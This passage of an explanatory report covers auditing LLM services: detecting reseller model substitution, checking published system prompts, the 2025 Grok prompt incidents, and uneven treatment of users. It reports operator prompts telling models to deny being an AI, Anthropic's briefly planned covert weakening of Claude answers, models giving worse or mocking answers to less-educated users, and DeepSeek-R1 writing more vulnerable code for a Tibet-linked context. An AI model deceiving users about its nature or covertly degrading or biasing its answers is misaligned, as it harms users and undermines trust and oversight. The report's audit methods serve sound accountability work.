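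Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in total. LLMmap, with newer models added to its database, identified a model other than the one advertised at 11 endpoints (45.83%). At three more, it identified the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

Some of the 11 failures are probably classification errors rather than substitutions. In four of them, LLMmap identified a newer or more capable model than the reseller had advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would have little reason to make that substitution.

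At two services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 also failed. LLMmap matched it to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and this has become the study's best-known result. But these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved 3.33% of the same problems when the team tested it. A model that small could hardly have come so close to GPT-5, so LLMmap was probably wrong about which model answered, at least for those questions. The endpoints may still have differed from the official one in some other way.

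The case of DeepSeek-Reasoner at one of the services is more convincing because two kinds of evidence point to the same substitution. LLMmap identified the model as DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering, and the service's version scored 38.89 points below the official score on AIME.

How many of the 11 are real also depends on LLMmap's false-alarm rate, on which the studies disagree. Zhang and colleagues set up three honest endpoints themselves, and LLMmap wrongly flagged them 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure. In KBF's tests, LLMmap flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints, a rate that would produce seven or eight. The true rate for this study is probably closer to the lower figure, since LLMmap correctly named all eight official endpoints, but the resellers may have added prompts that made it less reliable.

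The largest fall in quality was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap's fingerprinting identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The resellers' scores are so similar that a shared supplier or software fault is also plausible, especially as 11 of the 17 services run on the same open-source program or one derived from it.

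Zhang and colleagues write that a match with another model supports the claim of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that it doesn't show the operator's intent. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model is authentic either, since a close enough imitation could pass. The researchers don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test.

### Why surveys of resellers disagree

*Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), a survey by BazaarLink, a company in that market, found far fewer problems. It covered 171 reseller endpoints over two weeks in April 2026. Ten (5.8%) showed at least one sign of substitution. Of the 149 with enough data, two showed signs repeatedly.

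| Survey | Resellers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2025 | 3 popular with researchers | 11 of 24 endpoints |
| *KBF*, 2026 | 6, unnamed | 7 of 28 endpoints |
| BazaarLink, April 2026 | Unnamed | 10 of 171 endpoints |

In their surveys, Zhang and colleagues and the KBF team count each model at each reseller separately, while BazaarLink seems to count a reseller's address once, however many models the reseller sells. By that count, all three resellers in Zhang and colleagues' study would have failed, so the surveys disagree by more than the difference between their percentages.

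Sampling explains part of the difference between the two sets of results. Zhang and colleagues chose three services that researchers used heavily, in a market where users are often short of money and have no official alternative. BazaarLink doesn't explain how it chose its 171 endpoints, which may include many ordinary resellers.

The methods also differ. Zhang and colleagues counted a failure whenever one fingerprinting tool named the wrong model. BazaarLink required several kinds of evidence to agree, which reduces false alarms but misses more substitutions. It made 625 test runs, fewer than four per endpoint, so it would often have missed a reseller that substituted models only occasionally. It reports a 94.4% detection rate and no false alarms, but it tested 18 simulated substitutions and only 6 genuine models to get these figures.

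BazaarLink also sells access to AI models, as it discloses in its *llm-api.net probe report* and similar pages about individual resellers. This could bias the results in either direction, because BazaarLink gains if customers distrust its competitors but loses if they distrust resellers in general. It withholds the names of the endpoints in the survey, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

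Six of the seven flags in KBF's survey were on Claude models, which were among the most expensive it tested. Seven resellers sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. KBF flagged the cheaper version at five of them and the more expensive version at one. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints, but they compared different models and resellers, and other differences between these could easily hide the effect of price.

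These surveys suggest that the risk of substitution varies greatly between resellers, and that a bargain price for an expensive model is a reason to test it. They aren't enough to estimate how common substitution is in the whole market.

### How many requests it takes to catch partial substitution

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, calculate in advance how many requests an audit needs. Their method, IRIS, prompts a model for random numbers or strings, such as eight random digits. Models are poor at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way, so some answers are very unlikely to have come from the claimed model. The paper calls such an answer a tell.

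Let ε be the share of requests that the reseller diverts to a substitute, and q the share of the substitute's answers that are tells. Assume for now that the genuine model never produces one. Each request then has a probability of εq of giving the reseller away, and the chance that m requests all fail to do so is

(1 − εq)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εqm)

To keep this chance below δ, the auditor needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

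Suppose the reseller diverts a tenth of its traffic, half of the substitute's answers are tells, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing them all. Then m = ln 20 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 3.00 / 0.05, or about 60 requests. On average, six of the 60 will reach the substitute and three will produce tells. If the reseller diverts only a twentieth of its traffic, the auditor needs about 120 requests.

The requests have to come from separate conversations, in case the reseller's routing is sticky, as Anthropic's was.

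In practice, the genuine model sometimes produces tells too. If it does so in 1% of requests, an honest endpoint has a 45% chance of producing at least one tell in 60 requests, so a single tell is no longer proof. To keep both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at 5%, the auditor now needs about 130 requests and should flag the endpoint if four or more produce tells.

If the genuine model produces tells 10% of the time, diverting a tenth of the traffic raises the overall rate only from 10% to 14%, and the auditor needs roughly 700 requests to detect the change. Halving the diverted share, ε, nearly quadruples that number to about 2,600, by the same inverse-square rule as in the deposit example. The required number of requests grows roughly with 1/ε when the genuine model very rarely produces tells, and with 1/ε² when its tells are common.

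Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS by mixing real answers from 17 commercial models. When 30% of 80 requests were diverted to another model, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. This average excludes 54 of the 272 possible pairs, which were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related. A reseller who wants to avoid detection might well choose a closely related model.

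IRIS can also flag differences that customers may not care about. Its team compared hosts of the same open-weight model, found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs, and attributed this to quantization and serving software. In KBF's tests, IRIS flagged 4 of 16 genuine endpoints, far more than expected from the IRIS team's false-alarm rate.

KBF can also detect partial substitution by asking its questions in two rounds. In simulations, it reached 95% power once a cheap substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes similar in quality to the claimed model, the required share was 22% to 55%.

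### When the official endpoint is the reference

For closed models, all of these tests use the developer's endpoint as the reference. KBF's threat model assumes that the reseller may cheat and that the official endpoint is genuine. Wang and colleagues state that AgentProv can't be used on a closed model without a trusted reference.

If a developer replaced its flagship with a smaller model under the same name, a reseller that passed on every request would still match the official endpoint. An auditor who compared the reseller with answers collected before the change might flag the reseller for the developer's switch. Testing the official endpoint again would reveal the change. But if the developer had served the smaller model from the first day, these tests would not reveal it, because the reseller and the official endpoint would always match.

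## Published system prompts and tests for hidden ones

A model can pass every test of its identity and still follow instructions that the user never sees. Some developers publish their system prompts, which lets users read at least part of what comes before their messages. But users can't tell from the published text how much is missing or whether the service uses it.

### Who publishes system prompts

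| Developer | What it publishes | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for its Claude apps, with past versions | September 2026 |
| xAI | Prompts for Grok in its apps, on X and through the API | November 2025 |
| OpenAI | Prompts for Codex, but none for ChatGPT | April 2026 |
| Google | None for its chat app | April 2026 |
| Meta | None for its own hosted service | July 2025 |
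| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | None | November 2025 |

Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products, though xAI has also published its prompts. His claim otherwise fits the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which found no disclosure by OpenAI or Google in July 2025, nor for the services that Meta and DeepSeek host themselves.

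The archive lets outsiders see how the prompts have changed. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 line by line. Anthropic added a ban on reproducing lyrics and an instruction to keep answers brief, and removed a passage about ending abusive conversations. A user who noticed in September that Claude's answers had become shorter could have found a likely reason in a few minutes by comparing the prompts.

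xAI keeps its prompts in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that it covered Grok 3 and Grok 4, the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X, and a feature that explains posts. It also included the text that xAI puts ahead of API customers' own prompts. When Willison looked into the similar text that OpenAI adds for GPT-5, there was no official documentation, only a version that another user had recovered and Willison could not confirm.

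OpenAI is more open than Anthropic about the prompts for its programming tools. Anyone can read the prompts in the public code of OpenAI's Codex, including an instruction from April 2026 never to mention goblins unless relevant. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompt for Claude Code, so users would not have learned from its prompt archive about the length limits that made Claude Code slightly worse that month.

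### What the published text leaves out

For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt, which the apps use in some chats with web search turned off. The page states that other chats use versions Anthropic doesn't publish, and that none of these prompts apply to the API.

The apps also seem to add instructions beyond the published prompt. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, its reply included detailed rules that were not in that prompt. The reply described them as part of separate instructions for particular features, and listed others for memory, past chats, web search and creating files. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's page. Willison had also found, in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (May 2025), that Anthropic's published prompts left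 out the tool instructions.

A copy of the opening prompt would not include text added later in the conversation. Codex, for example, can insert a reminder of the user's goal at the end of a turn, and a chat app could add a safety warning after a worrying message. A provider testing a new prompt on some users may also publish only the old one. Saved memories differ for each user, so a provider can't publish them for everyone, but it could publish the instructions that tell the model how to use them.

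The largest gap is in prompts written by app developers, because a model developer's archive covers only its own products. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), more than 10,000 websites run chatbot plugins from outside companies, many of them for customer service. A shop's chatbot may therefore run on a model whose developer publishes the prompts for its own products, while the shop's instructions stay hidden.

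In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took the system prompts of 88 commercial products from public collections of leaked and disclosed prompts, and labelled each relevant instruction as positive (protecting users) or negative (working against them). Three experts had to agree on each negative label. Only 74 of the 2,420 labels were negative, but they were spread over 34 of the products (39%). One prompt told the model never to say that it was an AI, and another told it to work personal information into answers without explaining where it came from. The sample favours products whose prompts are easy to obtain, so 39% is not a reliable estimate for all apps.

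OpenAI publishes a different kind of document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, including whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's system prompt without changing the Model Spec. An auditor can therefore use the Model Spec to judge whether an answer breaks OpenAI's stated rules, but not to find out what ChatGPT received before it gave that answer.

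### The Grok incidents of 2025

Changes to the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused three public scandals in 2025. Two came before xAI made its prompt repository public and one came after, so they are a good test of whether publishing prompts helps.

In February, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users discovered the instruction itself. According to Techyes' *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*, xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed the change. He blamed an employee who had edited the prompt without asking anyone, and said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them.

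On 14 May, the Grok bot on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. This time, users noticed the odd answers. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok was back to normal after a few hours. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the edit bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to stop unreviewed edits, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub. In the statement, quoted by IT-Online, it said the public would be able to review "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

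In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. xAI traced this to a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July that added old instructions it no longer meant to use. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new prompt.

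#### Whether a public repository would have helped

There was no repository in February or May. If xAI had been updating one by hand, it probably would not have shown either edit, because an employee who skips approval is unlikely to post the change publicly. A repository that updated automatically when the live prompt changed would probably have shown each edit immediately.

The repository existed by July, but Willison pointed out that it had never included one of the lines xAI blamed, which told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Before xAI explained the cause, Willison had suspected a different line, which was in the repository and encouraged well-supported claims that were politically incorrect. That explanation was plausible but apparently wrong. Willison urged xAI to update the repository automatically, but even that might not have been enough, because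 the old instructions came in through other code. The repository would have had to record the final text that reached the model.

The prompt probably wasn't the whole cause either. Maginative quotes a post in which Musk said he had spent several hours on the system prompt without solving the problem, and blamed the underlying model. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, similarly argued that a small change to the prompt doesn't make other companies' models praise Nazis. Someone who read only the prompt could not have predicted how badly Grok would behave.

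xAI's record since then is mixed. Later in July it published prompt edits for two faults in the new Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own and had picked up the name "MechaHitler" from a web search for its surname. In January 2026 Grok was producing large numbers of sexualised images of women and children, and public statements from Grok said that urgent fixes were under way. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported that the safety instructions on GitHub had not changed for two months. Either xAI had left those instructions alone or it had changed them without publishing the change, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

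The repository was still useful to xAI's critics. Tech Policy Press cited a line in it that told Grok the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Without the repository, critics would have had to rely on a leaked copy, which xAI could have disputed.

### Testing whether a service uses its published prompt

In 2025 Levin and colleagues published a statistical test for companies that suspect someone has copied their system prompt. It compares a service's answers with answers generated under a known prompt, so an auditor can also use it to check a prompt that a provider has published. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes the test and adapts it to look for political and religious steering.

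The auditor puts n questions to the service and collects k answers to each. The auditor then puts the same questions to the same model through the API, with the published text as the system prompt, and again collects k answers to each. A separate program, called an embedding model, converts every answer into a list of numbers, or vector, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The auditor averages the vectors on each side to get μ₁ and μ₂, and calculates their cosine similarity:

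s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|)

The result is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. For example, the averages (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.96, though real vectors contain hundreds of numbers rather than two.

A permutation test, like the one in log probability tracking, shows whether 0.96 is unusually low. Here the auditor shuffles answers only within each question, so both groups have the same mix of topics.

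Kröger and Barkett tried this with five questions per topic at the 5% significance level. In most trials they compared a short neutral prompt with the same prompt plus a biased instruction. In the rest they used identical prompts to check for false alarms.

| Added bias | Models | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A religious outlook | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
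| Unspoken sympathy for a conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| A conservative Christian outlook, written into Grok 4's real prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy results are the most impressive because the test missed only one change, even though the prompts told the models not to mention the belief and the questions were about general matters such as inequality and schools. These models are old now, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model.

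The Grok result shows only that the test can detect one fairly heavy edit, because all 37 detections involved the same edited prompt, which mentioned traditional or religious values in several places. There were only 13 trials of unchanged prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Kröger and Barkett generated the answers on both sides themselves and did not test Grok's live service, so their result is not evidence that xAI was using the prompt it had published.

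#### Difficulties with a live service

To test whether a live service uses its published prompt, an auditor has to match every other condition. For Claude, that means turning off web search and memory, and hoping that the chat uses the published version, since not all chats do. The auditor also has to guess which model snapshot the app runs, because developers don't disclose it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that results from an API may not hold for the chat app. A service could therefore fail the test even if it uses the prompt it published.

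As with the change detectors, a failure doesn't identify the cause, and Kröger and Barkett note that even a typing error in the prompt can produce one. An auditor can also compare two batches of answers from the service to see whether it is consistent with itself. Comparing answers produced under the published prompt with answers produced under a slightly altered copy shows how small a change the test can detect with those questions.

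When the test finds no difference, the auditor can conclude only that the evidence is insufficient. A hidden instruction may affect just one subject. Kröger and Barkett's questions for Grok, on matters such as emergency powers and prayer in schools, would probably have missed February's instruction about sources on Musk and Trump. May's instruction would have been much easier to catch because it affected answers to unrelated questions.

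Most apps have no published prompt to compare with. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* proposes classifying an app's answers instead, to judge whether its operator has given the chatbot a hidden goal that works against customers. Its dataset covers 15 models from five families. An auditor using such a classifier doesn't need the operator's prompt, but does need examples of the kinds of manipulation to look for.

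### When recovered prompts agree

Users have recovered many unpublished prompts and posted them in public collections, but a model may have made up the text. Lin and colleagues asked the collections' maintainers how they check for this. The maintainers said they compare copies from separate chats, since an invented prompt would probably change from one chat to the next.

Lin and colleagues also compared the collections with each other. They measured the overlap between two copies as

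overlap = 2M / (A + B)

where M is the number of matching characters and A and B are the lengths of the copies. They found a second copy for 50 of the 88 products. The best match exceeded 70% for 22 products, 90% for 12, and was 99% or more for 8. The other 38 products appeared in only one collection.

If two people separately obtain the same long text, word for word, that is good evidence that the text is real. Lin and colleagues treat the collections as independent because different people maintain them, but one maintainer could have copied from another, which would also produce near-identical texts. A model can also give separate users the same wrong text. When a user of Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, seemed to have obtained its prompt, Willison noted that the model might have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

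A poor match between two copies of a system prompt is weak evidence that either is fake. One copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters, and another, which included full tool descriptions, had 237,000. Their overlap could not exceed 60% even if the longer copy contained every word of the shorter one. Two copies of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by only 26%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to different dates and tool settings.

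Even if the copies agree perfectly, they may all lack the same block of text, perhaps because it appears only when a certain feature is on. The provider may also have changed the prompt since, or may give other users a different one.

### The case for secrecy, and two alternatives

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) collects from the literature several reasons companies have for keeping prompts private. Someone who knows the exact wording of a model's instructions may find it easier to write a message that overrides them. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI said it wrote the instructions behind ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems without simply giving them the answers, with teachers. A competitor with that text could quickly copy much of the feature. Companies also worry that people will use the published rules to get around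 a model's safeguards, for instance by avoiding whatever makes it refuse.

These concerns are reasonable, but they don't apply equally to every line of a prompt. Anthropic publishes many of its refusal rules, and some should work even on people who have read them. For example, the ban on song lyrics exempts works from before 1929, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of a work's date, not the user's claim. Secrecy also protects less than companies might hope, because determined people can already find the prompts of dozens of products online. Ordinary users are less likely to look for them, but nearly 90% of users surveyed in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Lin et al., 2026) wanted more transparency about system prompts.

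A provider could also make itself accountable without publishing its system prompts. Lin and colleagues propose confidential inspection, in which developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before release and the auditors publish only whether each one passed. This would protect trade secrets and keep the wording from would-be abusers, but users would have to trust the auditors. It could also delay urgent fixes. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night in 2025 to curb the model's flattery, and waiting for an outside review would have left users with the worse version for longer. Auditors could allow urgent edits and inspect them afterwards.

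Review before release would not have caught the unauthorised Grok edits, which bypassed xAI's own checks. A commitment published automatically each time the prompt changed could help. The provider's system would combine the new prompt with a long random number, hash the result and publish the hash with the time. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short prompt and checking the guess against the hash. The provider would give the auditor the prompt and the random number, and the auditor would recompute the hash to confirm that it matched the published one. If a hash appeared that no auditor had approved, everyone would know that the prompt had changed, though not how. The provider also could not later pass off a different text as the one it had committed to.

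To catch a fault like July's, the hash would have to cover the instructions that actually reached the model. That is difficult because some details, such as the date and the user's memories, differ between conversations. The provider could instead commit to the fixed text and the code that assembles the full prompt. Proving that the servers used that text and code would still take evidence beyond the hash, such as attested hardware.

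Reading the right prompt may not be enough to predict a model's behaviour. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about how reliably models follow these instructions. US federal procurement policy has begun to include rules about the wording of prompts, and they warn that such rules can give a false sense of control. Auditors who inspect a prompt confidentially should also run the model with it and study the answers.

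## Different answers for different users and for auditors

Suppose the tenant and a neighbour type the same question about a deposit into the same app on the same evening and get different advice. The difference may be due to chance, or the provider may have given the two accounts different models, instructions or amounts of thinking. The model may also have adjusted its answers based on information it had about each person.

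### Differences that providers document

Providers' own pages describe many of these differences. The examples below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* and *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| Reason | Documented example |
|---|---|
| Plan | Free ChatGPT accounts get GPT-5.6 Luna, while Plus accounts can choose GPT-6 |
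| Quota | A customer on the $200 Pro plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves to GPT-5.6 Thinking |
| Region | Free users' limits on GPT-5.5 could vary by market |
| Staged release | GPT-6 reaches some eligible paid accounts before others |
| Memory | Text in a saved memory can trigger a safety check that moves a Claude conversation to another model |
| Topic | Claude Fable 5.1 hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 |
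| Inferred age | ChatGPT has tighter rules on subjects such as dangerous activities for users OpenAI believes are under 18 |

A plan can also limit how much text the model reads. GPT-5.5 Instant could take in 16,000 tokens on a free account, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. A tenant who pasted a 40-page lease might have got a worse answer on a free account, even from the same model.

Two people on the same plan can get different models if one of them has reached a usage limit. Plus customers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which a mini version answered until the limit reset. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 mini became the fallback in March 2026 for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it did not appear in the model menu, so users could not choose it themselves.

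Trials on part of the traffic are harder to see. OpenAI says it periodically adjusts its models' default thinking time on the basis of ongoing experiments. If an experiment covers only some accounts, two customers with the same plan, model and setting can get different amounts of thinking until it ends. (A cut for everyone is easier to catch, because one account's earlier records are enough.)

### Routing by topic

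GPT-5's router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The *GPT-5 System Card* adds that OpenAI continuously retrained the router on signals such as when users switched models. The same question could therefore go to a different model a month later, even if the models themselves had not changed.

After complaints that ChatGPT's routing between models was opaque, OpenAI let users see which model had answered by hovering over the "Regenerate" button, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. In 2026, when GPT-5.5 Instant passed a question to the Thinking model, ChatGPT still did not always show this if the reasoning was brief.

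In September 2025 OpenAI began routing some ChatGPT conversations to different models for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* had announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Users who had chosen GPT-4o, many of them attached to its manner, objected when other models answered. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replying that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". The Decoder reported that users got no notice of a switch.

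That is a poor form of disclosure, because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask, and models sometimes give the wrong name. Each message is also routed separately, so "Which model are you?" might go back to GPT-4o because it is not an emotional question. OpenAI later seems to have added a visible label. A user in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* quotes OpenAI's explanation of a "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appears under a reply.

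The rerouting was partial substitution in that people selected one model and another answered. OpenAI had announced the policy and said its motive was safety, but someone who read only the chat would not have known about the switch.

Anthropic's current fallbacks are easier to notice. Automated checks screen every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. If they flag one, the app usually reruns it on an Opus model, displays a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus, even for harmless questions, until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

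The checks also cover memories, files and search results, so two people can type identical words and get answers from different models because one of them has a saved note about laboratory work. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, however, a flagged API request returns a normal response that is marked as a refusal and names the policy area, and developers have to set up any retry on another model themselves.

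An answer can also depend on who the user is. Anthropic gives some organisations fewer restrictions on cybersecurity or biology once it has verified them. It says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is refining its checks by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". It doesn't list the signals, so an outsider can't be sure that two test accounts match on them.

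### Weaker answers without a notice

Anthropic briefly had a policy of giving some users worse answers without telling them. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a 319-page document on the model's capabilities and safety. The card described limits on the model's help with building frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the original text, which said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal calculations or applying a small trained adjustment to its weights.

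Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An auditor sending randomly chosen requests would have needed about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering it. The auditor would then have had to recognise a deliberately weakened answer to a specialist question. The identity tests described earlier would not have helped much, because their prompts have nothing to do with building language models. Engineers who build language models would have triggered the safeguard far more often, but they might have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

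People learned of the policy because Anthropic disclosed it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers, including some who usually side with the company, objected within hours. Their main complaint was that a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. The 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model.

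Willison also quotes Anthropic's reason for originally making the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. An invisible one could be targeted more narrowly and released sooner, with few false alarms. This is a real engineering advantage, but it depends on users not knowing when they have received a worse answer, and other providers could use the same argument to justify limits they never disclose.

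### What the model infers

A model can also treat users differently even when the provider's settings are the same for all of them. Its answers may change in response to a name, a spelling mistake or a remark about someone's job.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) studied whether ChatGPT's answers vary with the user's name. The researchers replayed the first messages of real conversations with different stored names and had a language model compare the answers. In one example, a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request, the difference disappeared.

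Answers vary by chance, so one pair of answers can't show that a model treats users differently because of their names. Suppose a model suggests education projects with probability p to a user with a woman's name and probability q to a user with a man's name, and otherwise suggests engineering projects. A stereotyped pair, with education for her and engineering for him, occurs with probability p(1 − q), and the reverse occurs with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q. If p and q are both 50%, a quarter of pairs will fit the stereotype and a quarter will reverse it, so the difference is zero. Eloundou and colleagues used a net measure of this kind.

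"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" compared pairs of answers to the same request, changing only the user's name, and found no significant difference in quality by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, though the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2% when users asked for a story. A language model judged the pairs, and its judgements agreed well with people's on gender but less well on race. Because the study changed only the name, it missed differences in how people write. Outsiders can't repeat it because the conversations are private.

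Other cues had larger effects on models of the same period. For *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. On the 817 that test common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate for users with little education or limited English. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% with no biography. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. Few people introduce themselves with a biography, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs were caricatures, so real users probably saw smaller effects.

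A cue can also affect unrelated work. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27.2% of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so the difference had to come from the model rather than from DeepSeek's servers recognising the customer or altering the request. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggested that the difference was a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

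Newer models still change their answers depending on who seems to be asking. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a test of smoking-cessation advice from six commercial models from four providers. All six mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Part of that gap is good medical practice. More strangely, five of the six gave fewer facts to people who presented themselves as experts than to novices. The models may have left out basics that experts would already know, which would be reasonable in conversation but unhelpful to anyone relying on a complete answer.

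The cue that tells a model about a user can reverse the direction of a measured bias. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares answers for users aged 35 to 54 with answers for those over 55. On a set of questions about personal conflicts, the difference was +0.009 when the user stated an age and −0.019 when the cue was a human-written chat history. Both differences were small but statistically significant. An auditor who tried only one of these cues could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on which one they chose.

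### Separating the model from the provider

These studies changed the text that the model received, which tests how it responds to the user's words. To find out whether the provider treats accounts differently, an auditor has to send identical text from different accounts. If the answers change with the account, something on the provider's side is responsible, such as a router, an added instruction or a stored memory.

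Some cases involve both. OpenAI estimates a user's age and applies different rules based on that estimate. With memory, the provider chooses which notes to insert and the model decides what to do with them. *ConMem* (2026) examines that second step by generating one answer with a particular memory and one without it. A separate AI judge decides whether the memory changed the answer, and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky. An auditor could do the same with any app that lets users delete individual memories, as long as they run each version enough times to measure how much answers ordinarily vary.

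### Matched accounts

Comparing accounts is harder than comparing prompts. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes an attempt to use simulated users to audit health advice from consumer chatbots. The researchers varied location, browsing context and ideological cues, but could not learn which signals the services used. Chatbots don't disclose whether location, cookies, device or subscription affects an answer, and some sessions can't be fully reset, so when two accounts got different answers, the researchers could not attribute the difference to any single cause.

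Random assignment solves part of this problem. To test whether a history of asking about tenants' rights changes the advice on the deposit, an auditor can open a set of accounts on the same plan, with the same settings and similar devices, and toss a coin for each one. The auditor then spends a week asking about tenants' rights on the accounts that came up heads and about cooking on the others. Signals unknown to the auditor, including any experiments the provider is running, will be split between the groups by chance. A difference in the advice larger than chance would produce must come from the histories, even if nobody can say how the service used them.

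Testers should ask the question in new conversations, from all the accounts at about the same time, because the model or the server load could change during the day. They should also ask it several times from each account to see how much the answers vary within one account. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which group each answer came from.

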